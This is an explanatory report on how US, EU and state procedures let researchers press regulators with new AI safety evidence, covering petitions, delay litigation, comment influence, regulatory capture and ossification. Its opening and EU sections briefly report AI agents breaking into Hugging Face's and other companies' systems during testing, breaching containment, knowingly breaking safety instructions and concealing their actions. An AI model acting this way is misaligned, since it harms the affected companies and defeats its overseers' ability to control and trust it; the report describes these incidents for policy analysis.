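The duty to respond covers comments on a proposed rule. Evidence that appears a month after the agency issues the rule comes too late for the agency to address in the rule or for a court to consider when reviewing it. The duty also does not cover evidence about a danger that no agency has proposed to regulate.

Some of the most important AI safety evidence of 2026 came out when US agencies had no rule on controlling AI agents open for comment, so none of them had to respond to it. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly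 break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Google model also entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The invented example rule would not have required agencies to respond to this evidence, because it covers only biological misuse.

### How to petition for a rule

Section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act lets any interested person petition an agency at any time to issue, amend or repeal a rule. If the agency refuses, section 555(e) requires it to give prompt notice and usually a brief statement of its reasons. A petitioner may get a much shorter answer than a commenter would find in a final rule's preamble, but does not have to wait for the agency to propose a rule.

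The Act does not set a format for petitions, but some agencies have their own. Heading the document "petition for rulemaking" avoids any argument about whether the agency received one.

Suppose the agency has adopted the example rule with its 10^26 threshold. The agency wrote in the preamble that it had tested 20 smaller models without specialised biology data and all 20 scored below the 50% limit. Eighteen months later, the university laboratory tests 20 new models in the same size range. Nine score above 50%, because developers have learned to get more from the same amount of computing. The laboratory's petition should quote the agency's original finding, set the new scores beside it and propose replacement wording for the threshold. If the agency grants the petition, it still has to publish a proposal and take comments before changing the rule.

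Petitioners also need an agency with power over the subject, and no federal agency has general power over the release of AI models. The right to petition under section 553(e) does not cover Commerce's rules under the export-control statute or the Defense Production Act, because both statutes exempt those rules from section 553. A researcher therefore could not use that right to ask Commerce to revive its 2024 reporting proposal.

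### When the facts behind a rule change

The closest precedent for the laboratory's petition concerns show horses. Some trainers injure a horse's front legs, for example with heavy chains, so that it lifts its feet higher. This is called soring, and Congress banned the showing of sored horses. In 1979 the Agriculture Department prohibited chains heavier than eight or ten ounces, depending on the horse's age. It allowed lighter ones because evidence from three test clinics appeared to show that they did not cause soring, and it said it would consider a complete ban if soring continued.

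Researchers at Auburn University then tested the permitted devices. They found that ten-ounce chains caused bleeding and inflammation, and that even eight-ounce chains caused raw lesions on horses with existing scars. Chains of two, four and six ounces did no harm. Officials drafted stricter rules in 1982 but held them back to give the industry a chance to regulate itself. In 1984 one official acknowledged an "apparent inconsistency" between the regulations and the Auburn research, but the department did nothing.

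The American Horse Protection Association sued. It had never filed a formal petition, but in *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987) the D.C. Circuit treated its letters and meetings as one. The department's explanation was mainly two sentences in an affidavit, in which an official said he had reviewed the studies and believed the current regulations were the most effective. Judge Williams found this inadequate. He wrote that courts overturn refusals "only in the rarest and most compelling of circumstances", but pay special attention when a petitioner shows a radical change in the facts behind a rule.

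Assessing the Auburn study was the department's job, so the judges gave it a chance to explain its refusal or start a rulemaking, rather than ordering it to write a new rule. The department refused again, and the dispute went back to court. By 1990 the association was challenging newer rules that allowed devices of up to six ounces, the heaviest that Auburn had found harmless. The D.C. Circuit upheld those rules in an opinion by Judge Mikva. The association never got the complete ban it wanted, but the new limit matched Auburn's findings.

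The example agency would be in a similar position, because the nine models contradict the finding it based its threshold on. It could still refuse if, for example, it explained that the new scores came from a flaw in its test and that it was replacing the test first.

### When the agency refuses for the wrong reasons

In October 1999, 19 private organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The EPA invited comments on the petition 15 months later, received more than 50,000, and refused the request in September 2003. It argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over these gases. It also argued that regulating them would be unwise even if it had the power, because scientists had not unequivocally established the link between the gases and warming, and because regulation might hamper the President's negotiations with developing countries.

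The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). The majority described its review as narrow. But the Act required the EPA to set standards for pollutants that, in its judgment, endangered the public, so its reasons for refusing had to concern that danger. The EPA could refuse if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they did. Diplomatic strategy and some remaining scientific uncertainty were not sufficient reasons. If the science was too uncertain to support any judgment, the EPA had to say so.

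Justice Scalia objected that the Act did not limit the EPA's reasons for postponing its judgment. The text gives him some support, since it sets no deadline. But his reading would have let the EPA postpone its judgment forever by never formally taking up the question.

Later in 2007 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the refusal and sent the petition back to the EPA. The agency made its endangerment finding in December 2009, ten years after the petition, and repealed it in February 2026.

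The wording of an AI statute would therefore affect how much a petition could achieve. If Congress wrote that the agency "shall" require testing of models it judges dangerous, the agency would have to address the laboratory's scores, whereas "may" would let it cite other priorities more easily.

Agencies that cite limited resources for declining to regulate usually win in court. In *WildEarth Guardians v. EPA* (2014), the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's refusal to start regulating air pollution from coal mines, even though the agency had not decided how dangerous that pollution was. The EPA had cited its limited budget and more urgent work, and a small AI agency could truthfully do the same.

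Standing would be a problem for the laboratory here too. In *Gettman v. DEA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit held that the denial of a man's petition to loosen federal controls on marijuana did not by itself give him standing to sue.

### When the agency does not answer

Section 555(b) requires agencies to conclude matters within a reasonable time, and section 706(1) lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to discrete actions that the law requires. A court can therefore order an agency to answer a petition, but cannot order it to improve its regulation of AI in general.

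Courts use the TRAC factors to decide whether an agency has delayed too long. The factors are named after *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), in which the D.C. Circuit criticised the FCC's slowness in deciding whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. Judges apply a rule of reason, guided by any timetable Congress has set. They tolerate delay less when health is at stake than when only money is. They also consider who suffers from the delay and what other work the agency would have to put aside to act sooner. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding that officials acted in bad faith.

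The D.C. Circuit has said that a reasonable time is typically weeks or months, not years, but petitioners who won such orders had often waited much longer:

| Request | Wait before the court ruled | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Protect fish from dams on the Snake River (*In re American Rivers*, 2004) | More than 6 years | An answer within 45 days |
| Ban chlorpyrifos, a crop insecticide (*In re Pesticide Action Network*, 2015) | Nearly 8 years | A response by October 31, 2015 |
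| Tighten limits on lead dust in homes (*In re A Community Voice*, 2017) | 8 years | A proposed rule within 90 days |

These cases do not show how long a typical petition takes, because people rarely sue over short delays. The lead-dust case is the most worrying for AI. The EPA granted the petition in 2009 and accepted that its limits might not protect children enough, but then failed to propose new ones. When it acted in 2019, it cut the limit for floors by three-quarters. If an AI petition waited that long, the models it discussed would be obsolete. Eight years ago, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, an early text generator.

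A court may decline to order an agency to act even when the agency has missed a statutory deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had taken longer than the 180 days Congress allowed for reviewing generic drug applications. The D.C. Circuit declined to intervene because moving one company to the front of the queue would push the others back. An AI agency with a backlog of petitions could make the same argument.

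### A statute with a 90-day clock

The Toxic Substances Control Act gives petitioners much stronger rights. Anyone may petition the EPA to regulate a chemical, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within 90 days and publish its reasons for any denial. If the EPA denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. If the petition sought a new rule, the judge weighs the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the EPA.

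In November 2016, Food & Water Watch and other groups petitioned the EPA to stop the fluoridation of drinking water, arguing that it harmed children's brains. The EPA refused about three months later. Judge Edward Chen, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held a trial in 2020 and then waited for a federal scientific review to finish. In September 2024, after a second trial, he found that fluoridation posed an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children and ordered the EPA to act, leaving it to choose how. The EPA appealed.

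The deadline produced a quick refusal, but the court's decision took nearly eight years. The fresh hearing helped the petitioners more than the deadline did, because the judge could consider studies that did not exist when the EPA refused. Under ordinary review, he would normally have been limited to the EPA's record. The drawback of a fresh hearing is that a judge without scientific training has to choose between experts. No comparable procedure exists for frontier AI.

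### Petitions about AI

The best-known federal petitions on AI have been about particular uses, not the safety of frontier models. In 2023 Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to declare that the law against fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The commission deadlocked on the first petition, took public comments on a revised version, and in September 2024 decided not to start a rulemaking. Instead, it issued an interpretive rule stating that the existing law applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

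The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, petitioned the Federal Trade Commission in February 2020 for rules on commercial uses of AI. In 2022 the commission asked the public broad questions about automated decisions and other data practices, but it did not propose a rule on them.

Public Citizen got a clear answer about 14 months after its second petition, which is quick compared with the delay cases. The commission could also answer easily, because the answer needed no technical evidence and imposed nothing new. A petition about biological testing would require the agency to evaluate disputed experiments.

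### The EU's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act includes a channel for new evidence. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts, and Article 90 lets the panel send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

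That would suit the laboratory's original finding well. The smaller model falls just short of the EU's computing threshold, but the Commission can still designate a model that is as capable as the larger ones, and an alert could prompt it to do so.

The laboratory cannot send an alert itself. It would have to persuade members of the panel, who may start work on one without a request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60 current members, must then approve the alert. Three members can also ask the chair to arrange a public-evidence hearing with outside stakeholders, though the chair may refuse.

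The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes from its developer. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. If the office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not expressly require it to explain why. The regulation does require reasons when the office turns down the panel's request for a developer's documents. An American agency, by contrast, can take years to answer a petition but must normally explain a refusal.

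In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts during the year before its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, two months before those powers took effect. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at that point, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

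The panel has since influenced enforcement by other means. After a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, describes the panel's contribution but mentions no qualified alert.

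It is still unclear how far the Commission can go. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. An open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) urges the EU to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Even a successful alert would lead to action on particular models rather than to a new threshold for everyone.

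### Scheduled reviews in California and New York

In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A lower computing threshold would meet these criteria well because developers can estimate computing in advance, while a definition based on "specialised biology data" would meet them less well. The laboratory should address these criteria in its submission.

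California's ordinary petition procedure is much stronger. A state agency that receives a petition to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation must, within 30 days, deny it with written reasons or schedule a public hearing. But the procedure applies only to regulations, so the laboratory could not use it to lower a threshold that the legislature wrote into SB 53.

New York gives its AI office, DIGIT, more discretion over its annual report. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the report to include recommended updates to the RAISE Act, "if any", and any information the office considers relevant to safety, so the office could leave out the laboratory's evidence.

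Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the New York office. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The laboratory's scores probably would not qualify as an incident, because a high score on a biological test does not mean the model has harmed anyone or escaped control.

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Timing | Does it force an answer? |
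|---|---|---|---|
| Federal petition | Any interested person | Within a "reasonable time" | Yes, usually with brief reasons for a refusal |
| Toxic Substances Control Act petition | Anyone, but only about chemicals | 90 days | Yes, with published reasons for a refusal |
| California petition | Any interested person | 30 days | Yes, with written reasons or a hearing |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Two weeks from a complete alert | It forces a decision, but not clearly an explanation |
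| California review of definitions | The Department of Technology | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2027 | No, it only invites evidence |
| New York annual report | DIGIT | Yearly from January 2028 | No, and the office need not invite evidence |

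## Who changes the rules: evidence on quality and capture

For almost thirty years, researchers have studied whether public comments change US agency rules and whose comments do so. They have seldom been able to study whether the changed rules are better, which matters most for a safety rule.

Suppose the agency behind the example rule makes two changes after reading the comments. It lowers the threshold to 10^25 operations because of the laboratory's results, and it raises the score at which a model counts as dangerous from 50% to 60% because developers complained. A researcher could count both changes and see who had asked for them. But to judge whether the rule had improved, the researcher would need to know how many dangerous models the lower threshold caught and how many the higher score let through.

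### Do comments change rules?

Agencies often change proposals after people comment on them. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy.

But rules also change for reasons that have nothing to do with comments. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey used software to compare the individual duties in 954 pairs of proposed and final rules. Only 32% of the proposed duties survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 were modified, and agencies added about 6,700 new ones. The data do not show why these changes occurred. Because the software compares wording, it counts a heavily rewritten duty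 as dropped.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, came closer to showing whether comments cause revisions by using AI to match comments to the duties they discussed. They analysed 12,243 proposed duties from EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0% of the duties that at least five commenters had discussed, compared with 51.5% of the others. That gap may only reflect differences between rulemakings. Within the same rulemaking, the heavily discussed duties had 1.54 times the odds of revision, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the comments may have had no effect. Most of the revisions were to duties that nobody had mentioned.

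They also found that the EPA revised duties with at least one opponent about as often as duties with at least one supporter (62.3% and 68.3%). Officials do not seem to have made decisions by counting supporters and opponents, and the law does not require them to.

*Hearing, Not Heeding* (Alexander Love, 2026) examines 854 rules that federal agencies issued between 2017 and 2023, and distinguishes citing a comment from acting on it. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to make the rule easier to defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

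An agency can comply fully with the duty to respond, and its decision can still count toward Love's two-thirds. The example agency's decision counts because it kept its threshold, even though it tested 20 more models and explained its reasons. A decision by an agency that wrote only that it "believed the threshold was appropriate" would count in the same way. The figure therefore shows how often agencies decline to change a rule, but not how many of the rejected comments were right.

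The 115 former EPA regulators surveyed by Rachel Topazian and colleagues (2024) said they valued data and technical recommendations. But they may remember themselves as more open to evidence than they were, and the survey covered only one agency.

### Whose comments change rules?

The political scientist Marissa Golden studied 11 rules from the EPA, the federal car-safety agency and the housing department for *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) and found no consistent favouritism towards business. Businesses and their trade associations filed most of the comments on the environmental and car-safety rules, but officials mainly listened to commenters who agreed with what the agency already wanted to do. The sample is too small to settle whether agencies favour business.

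Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) reached a different conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?*, which covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters, but not others, had an important influence on the content of final rules. That influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. These were mostly obscure rules that drew about 42 comments each, so the result may not hold for a frontier AI rule with weekly news coverage.

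In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the first contacts with outsiders to the changes made after publication. They chose the EPA partly because scholars regard it as resistant to bribery and cosy relationships, so any tilt towards industry would more likely come from the procedure. Industry sent an average of 35 comments on each rule. Public interest groups sent an average of 2.4, and sent none on more than half of the rules.

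The EPA's preambles discussed an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the agency changed the rule on 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. Rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (correlation of 0.56).

The imbalance in who took part is much better established than its exact effect on the rules. The preambles generally did not name commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change came from industry and every strengthening change from public interest groups. They could not tell large changes from small ones. The students who classified the changes also disagreed often, with a reliability score as low as 0.36 for changes favouring the public interest, against a usual target of 0.75.

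*Inequality in Administrative Democracy* (Carpenter et al., 2022) analysed more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis. It also measured the wealth of more than 6,000 organisations. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and, when they did, had more success in shifting the content of the agencies' documents. This seems to have been mainly because they could pay for legal and technical expertise. Organisations with more members did no better than those with fewer.

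The team measured success by whether an organisation's wording turned up in the preamble of the final rule. But an agency may repeat a bank's argument only to reject it, and Love found agencies doing this. The result is therefore stronger evidence about whose concerns officials discuss than about who gets the outcome they want.

Fan and Yao studied 116 heavily discussed duties that the EPA had changed. Organisations outnumbered individuals among the commenters on 87% of the duties where the agency edited only the wording, and on 57% of those where it changed the substance. Organisations may therefore win many small edits, while individuals comment on the duties that change most. But the federal website hides organisations' names, so Fan and Yao had to infer who was writing from the comments' titles. One method classed 28.6% of commenters as organisations and a stricter one 14.4%.

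### Lobbying outside the comment period

Much of the contact between agencies and industry takes place before there is a proposal to comment on. In the air-pollution study, the EPA logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule at this stage, including meetings, calls and letters. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 and state regulators nine. Agencies do not have to record contacts before a proposal, so the true numbers may be higher.

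The rules on public comment encourage this. Because a large change to a proposal can mean another comment period, officials try to settle the important choices first, and they need technical information that only the industry has. One lawyer's guide advised companies to get involved at this stage because officials are most receptive then. A laboratory that first learns of the example rule from the Federal Register may find that the agency and the developers have already spent a year agreeing on how to measure computing.

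The same thing happened with the Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that limits banks' trading on their own account. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes Kimberly Krawiec's study of 450 meetings that officials held before proposing the rule. Financial institutions or their representatives attended 93.1% of them. Only 31 meetings were with groups that favoured strict regulation.

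Investors seem to think firms benefit from meeting with officials. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) compared the share prices of firms that lobbied on Dodd-Frank rules with those of their closest competitors. Firms that met with officials earned higher stock returns than similar firms that did not, but firms that only sent comments did not outperform their closest competitors.

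Lobbyists get another chance to influence a rule when the White House budget office reviews the draft. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed this way. Rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups lobbied, but there was no similar effect when only public interest groups did.

*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021), a later and larger study, gives a more favourable account of these early contacts. It examined 125 rules from the EPA, the workplace-safety regulator and the FCC between the early 1980s and 2009. All three agencies went well beyond the legal minimum in talking to interested people, and the talks influenced the rules. The team saw serious problems at the EPA and the safety regulator but thought other agencies could learn from parts of the FCC's approach.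 So contact before a proposal is a problem when only one side knows that the agency is working on a rule, but it is not a problem in itself.

An agency's duty to respond does not reduce this imbalance, because the duty begins only once the agency has proposed a rule. The agency could reduce the imbalance by recording its early meetings and inviting the laboratory to some of them. Federal officials did neither with their 2026 framework for frontier models, which they reviewed privately with the companies it covers.

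### How answering comments could itself help industry

Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture explains how an industry could dominate a rule without bribery. A company that leaves an objection out of its comments usually cannot raise it in court later, so its lawyers include every objection they can think of. The agency has to answer each significant one. It cannot limit how much anyone sends, and a court could strike down the rule if the agency misses a point. Officials therefore spend their time on the company's technical objections, and may drop a requirement that would take too long to defend.

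The volume also drives out other participants. A safety group with two staff members cannot check a developer's 200-page submission, so it comments on one issue or none. The docket then contains detailed objections from one side, and judges who review it see little evidence against them. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research with a similar contrast between organised interests and individuals, who tend to send mass comments with little new information.

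Courts do little to correct the imbalance. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the same 90 air-pollution rules. But courts have limited the incentive to flood an agency by letting officials ignore points that a company has buried in a long filing.

AI may not fit the theory neatly, since businesses cite fewer sources than other organisations in their AI comments. But Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. Companies with good access to officials have less need to overwhelm them with documents.

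As Carpenter argued in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a rule that matches what an industry wanted does not prove capture. In his account, someone alleging capture must first say what the public interest required and be open to correction about it. They must then show that the industry acted to move the policy and that its efforts moved it away from the public interest.

That standard is hard to meet. If developers ask the example agency to keep its threshold at 10^26 and it does, they may have captured the agency, or the laboratory's results may come from an unusual model. Even the 83% of changes that weakened the air-pollution rules could include good corrections. When the FDA required enough heat to ruin whitefish, a weaker rule would have been better. Telling a correction from a concession requires looking at particular changes and the reasons for them.

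### California's rules on automated decisions

In 2020 California voters approved a privacy law that directed a new agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to write rules on automated decisions. The rules give people a right to know when a company uses software to make certain important decisions about them and, in many cases, to opt out. The agency released an early draft in late 2023 and opened the formal comment period in November 2024. It finished the rules in September 2025, and companies must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027.

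Each version covered fewer systems than the one before. The 2023 draft covered any system that helped a person make a decision. The 2024 proposal covered systems whose output was a key factor in the decision. The final rule covers only systems that replace human decisions, or nearly replace them because no person is meaningfully involved.

The agency also narrowed other parts of the proposal:

| Subject | November 2024 proposal | Final rule | Correction or weaker safeguard? |
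|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI on personal data | A risk assessment if the model could make important decisions, identify people, create deepfakes or work as a large language model | A risk assessment if the company intends to train a system for important decisions or certain kinds of identification and profiling | Partly a correction, because almost any general-purpose model could do one of these things |
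| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Leaves those three out | Weaker safeguard |
| Targeted advertising | People could opt out of profiling for adverts, even by a company using only its own data | No such right, though people can still stop companies sharing their data for adverts | Disputed, because the privacy law treats a company's use of its own data more leniently |

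The change in which software the rule covers caused the sharpest disagreement. Suppose an employer's software gives a job applicant 40 points out of 100, and a recruiter rejects the applicant mainly because of that score. The 2024 proposal would have covered the software. The final rule does not cover it if the recruiter knows how to interpret the score, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it.

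Business groups said the proposal would have covered ordinary office software. Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had led the campaign for the privacy law, voted against opening the comment period because he thought the draft was far too broad. Unions and privacy groups replied that employers could now avoid the rule by adding a person who nearly always agrees with the machine. The conditions on the recruiter's role partly address this objection, but an applicant would struggle to find out whether the recruiter met them.

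In its published answers to the objections, the agency defended its legal power to regulate more widely but said many of the cuts were meant to simplify compliance for now. That is a legitimate reason, but it does not show that the earlier safeguards would have failed. Readers can see from the answers that the agency yielded to concerns about cost, and they can hold it to its suggestion that it might return to the subject.

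Staff first estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost $834 million in their first year. After the cuts, they lowered the estimate to $143 million and expected about 90% of the companies originally covered to fall outside the rules. They had no matching figure for what applicants, tenants and patients would lose. Most of the benefits the agency had estimated in dollars came from preventing cybercrime, which the package addressed through separate audits. When an agency estimates a safeguard's cost but not its value, it will tend to conclude that a weaker version is better.

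It is also unclear how much the comments contributed to the narrowing of the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to warn that the rules could have unintended consequences and impose substantial costs, and a group of state legislators had raised similar objections. On Carpenter's test, it is easy to show that businesses pushed for narrower rules and got them, but the two sides disagree about whether the public interest required the 2024 version.

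### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, independent experts chaired it, and nearly 1,000 participants took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

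The first draft listed six risks that developers had to assess: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the chairs were narrowing the law through a voluntary code.

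Both sides had support in the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which favors leaving discrimination out, since much weaker systems can discriminate too. But its preamble mentions discrimination as an example of such a risk. The final code kept discrimination off the mandatory list but requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. That restores some of what the March draft had removed, and leaves the developer to decide whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

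The chapter's provisions on publication became clearly weaker. Under the first draft, developers would have published their safety frameworks and reports, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Under the final code, they publish only summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers said that full publication could expose trade secrets and help attackers, but the first draft already allowed them to remove such material. As a result of the change, an outside laboratory that wants to check a developer's biological test will usually have less information.

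Another change, made in later drafts, mostly corrected a flaw by letting a developer skip some steps for a model that is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. Without this, a company that released a smaller version of a tested model would have had to repeat work that was unlikely to reveal anything. The change carries a risk because developers make the comparison themselves, and a smaller system is not always safer, as the laboratory's small model shows.

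The chairs kept the requirement for independent outside testing in the final code, even though trade groups had criticized it as going beyond the Act. The code makes exceptions for similarly safe models and for developers who search for a qualified tester but cannot find one.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the AI Office in April 2025 of giving large developers privileged access. Developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups mostly took part in larger meetings where they had little chance to speak. The AI Office had announced the workshops publicly in 2024. It held them because developers would have to follow the code, and it pointed out that every participant could send written comments on each draft.

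The access was unequal, as the AI Office's own description of the process confirms. How much it influenced the code is harder to say. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that developers did not control the outcome. But developers did get the weaker publication terms. Because the code is voluntary, the AI Office did not have to reply to comments point by point, so outsiders cannot check whether the chairs accepted an argument about security or gave way to pressure. California's published answers are often unsatisfying, but they show which reason the agency relied on.

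### Can a demand for evidence be a way to delay?

In both cases, opponents of a safeguard said that regulators had not shown it was necessary. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn against giving this argument too much weight in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is indispensable but object to withholding regulation until it meets a very high standard, because some risks are much harder to document than others.

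Regulators who act only on strong evidence will neglect new and diffuse risks. Unprecedented harms have left no records, and a chatbot's effect on a democracy is harder to measure than its rude answers. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release, so under that standard a company can postpone a rule by publishing less. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s both called for more research to delay regulation.

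Casper and his colleagues conclude that the first rules should produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A rule requiring developers to report the biological scores of all their models would fit this approach. The agency would not first have to prove that small models are dangerous, and within a year it would know much more about whether they are.

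The comment record gives some support to the suspicion of delay. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between AI companies' calls for evidence-based policy and how few sources the companies cite. They also refer to an earlier study of tobacco rules, which found that opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or lacked peer review. Neither finding reveals a company's motive, since a developer may sincerely think a threshold is arbitrary and still cite nothing.

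In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should guide regulation because rules built on hype can miss the real dangers and impose costs without benefit. They also want policy to speed up the production of evidence through pre-release testing, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers.

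The two groups therefore recommend many of the same first steps but differ on what to do about a serious risk that is still poorly understood. Casper and his colleagues worry more about waiting too long, and Bommasani and his colleagues about regulating the wrong thing. Which mistake is worse depends on whether it can be undone. An agency can repeal an unnecessary test, but nobody can reverse a successful biological attack, so the case for acting early is strongest for the kind of danger the example rule addresses. The case is weaker when the restriction would be costly or permanent.

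*Baltimore Gas* and *Prometheus* let a US agency act without proof, so the duty to respond causes delay mainly when officials fear losing in court so much that they try to answer every uncertainty with a new study.

In California, Governor Newsom has already used the laboratory's kind of evidence against regulation. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection could have supported covering more models, as the laboratory proposes, but Newsom instead asked a group of experts led by Li and two colleagues to study the subject. Their report recommended disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which has lighter duties and a threshold of 10^26 operations.

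## How much time the duty costs and how to shorten it

Officials who expect a lawsuit may spend months on evidence and explanations that no court would have demanded. Since the early 1990s, administrative lawyers have blamed this caution, along with steps added by Congress and successive Presidents, for ossification, in which agencies write rules more slowly or abandon them. Ossification could be especially harmful for frontier AI because the models a rule describes may be out of date before the rule takes effect.

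### The ossification thesis

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, used the word "ossification" to describe rulemaking at a Duke University conference in 1990, and the law professor Thomas McGarity built a theory on it. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), McGarity argued that notice and comment had so many procedures and required analyses that agencies were looking for ways to regulate with less public participation. He mainly blamed the courts. For a rule to survive judicial review, officials had to make a "Herculean effort" to assemble the record and write the preamble, which he thought might be the slowest part of rulemaking.

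Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had found an example at the federal car-safety agency, which lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. According to *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), the agency largely gave up on new rules and relied on recalls. A recall can fix a faulty brake but cannot put an airbag in every new car. An AI agency that gave up on the example rule could likewise wait for a dangerous release and then act against one company, as Commerce did with Anthropic, without answering any comments.

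In *The Procedure Fetish*, Nicholas Bagley (2019), a law professor at the University of Michigan, questions the usual view among lawyers that strict procedure makes agencies legitimate and protects them from capture. He thinks it does so less directly than they assume and may even make agencies less legitimate and easier to capture. Wagner's theory of information capture describes one way that could happen. Bagley writes particularly for his fellow liberals. He says Republicans promote bills such as the Regulatory Accountability Act because they know heavy procedure will severely hinder agencies, and he fears that liberals who defend procedure are helping them.

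The EPA repealed its endangerment finding only about six months after proposing to do so. The courts may still reverse the repeal, but procedure did not keep a determined agency from acting quickly. This weakens the usual defense of procedure, that it also protects good rules from hasty repeal.

### What the large samples show

The ossification thesis rests heavily on case studies of difficult rules. To test it more broadly, Yackee and Yackee collected all the rules that the Interior Department proposed or issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years before 1976 with the years after, when courts were reviewing rules more strictly.

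The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and completed about 88% of its proposals, almost the same share as before. But it took longer, finishing about 40% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, compared with about 80% before 1976. It still finished about 90% of the later rules within two years, and less than 1% of all the rules took five years or more.

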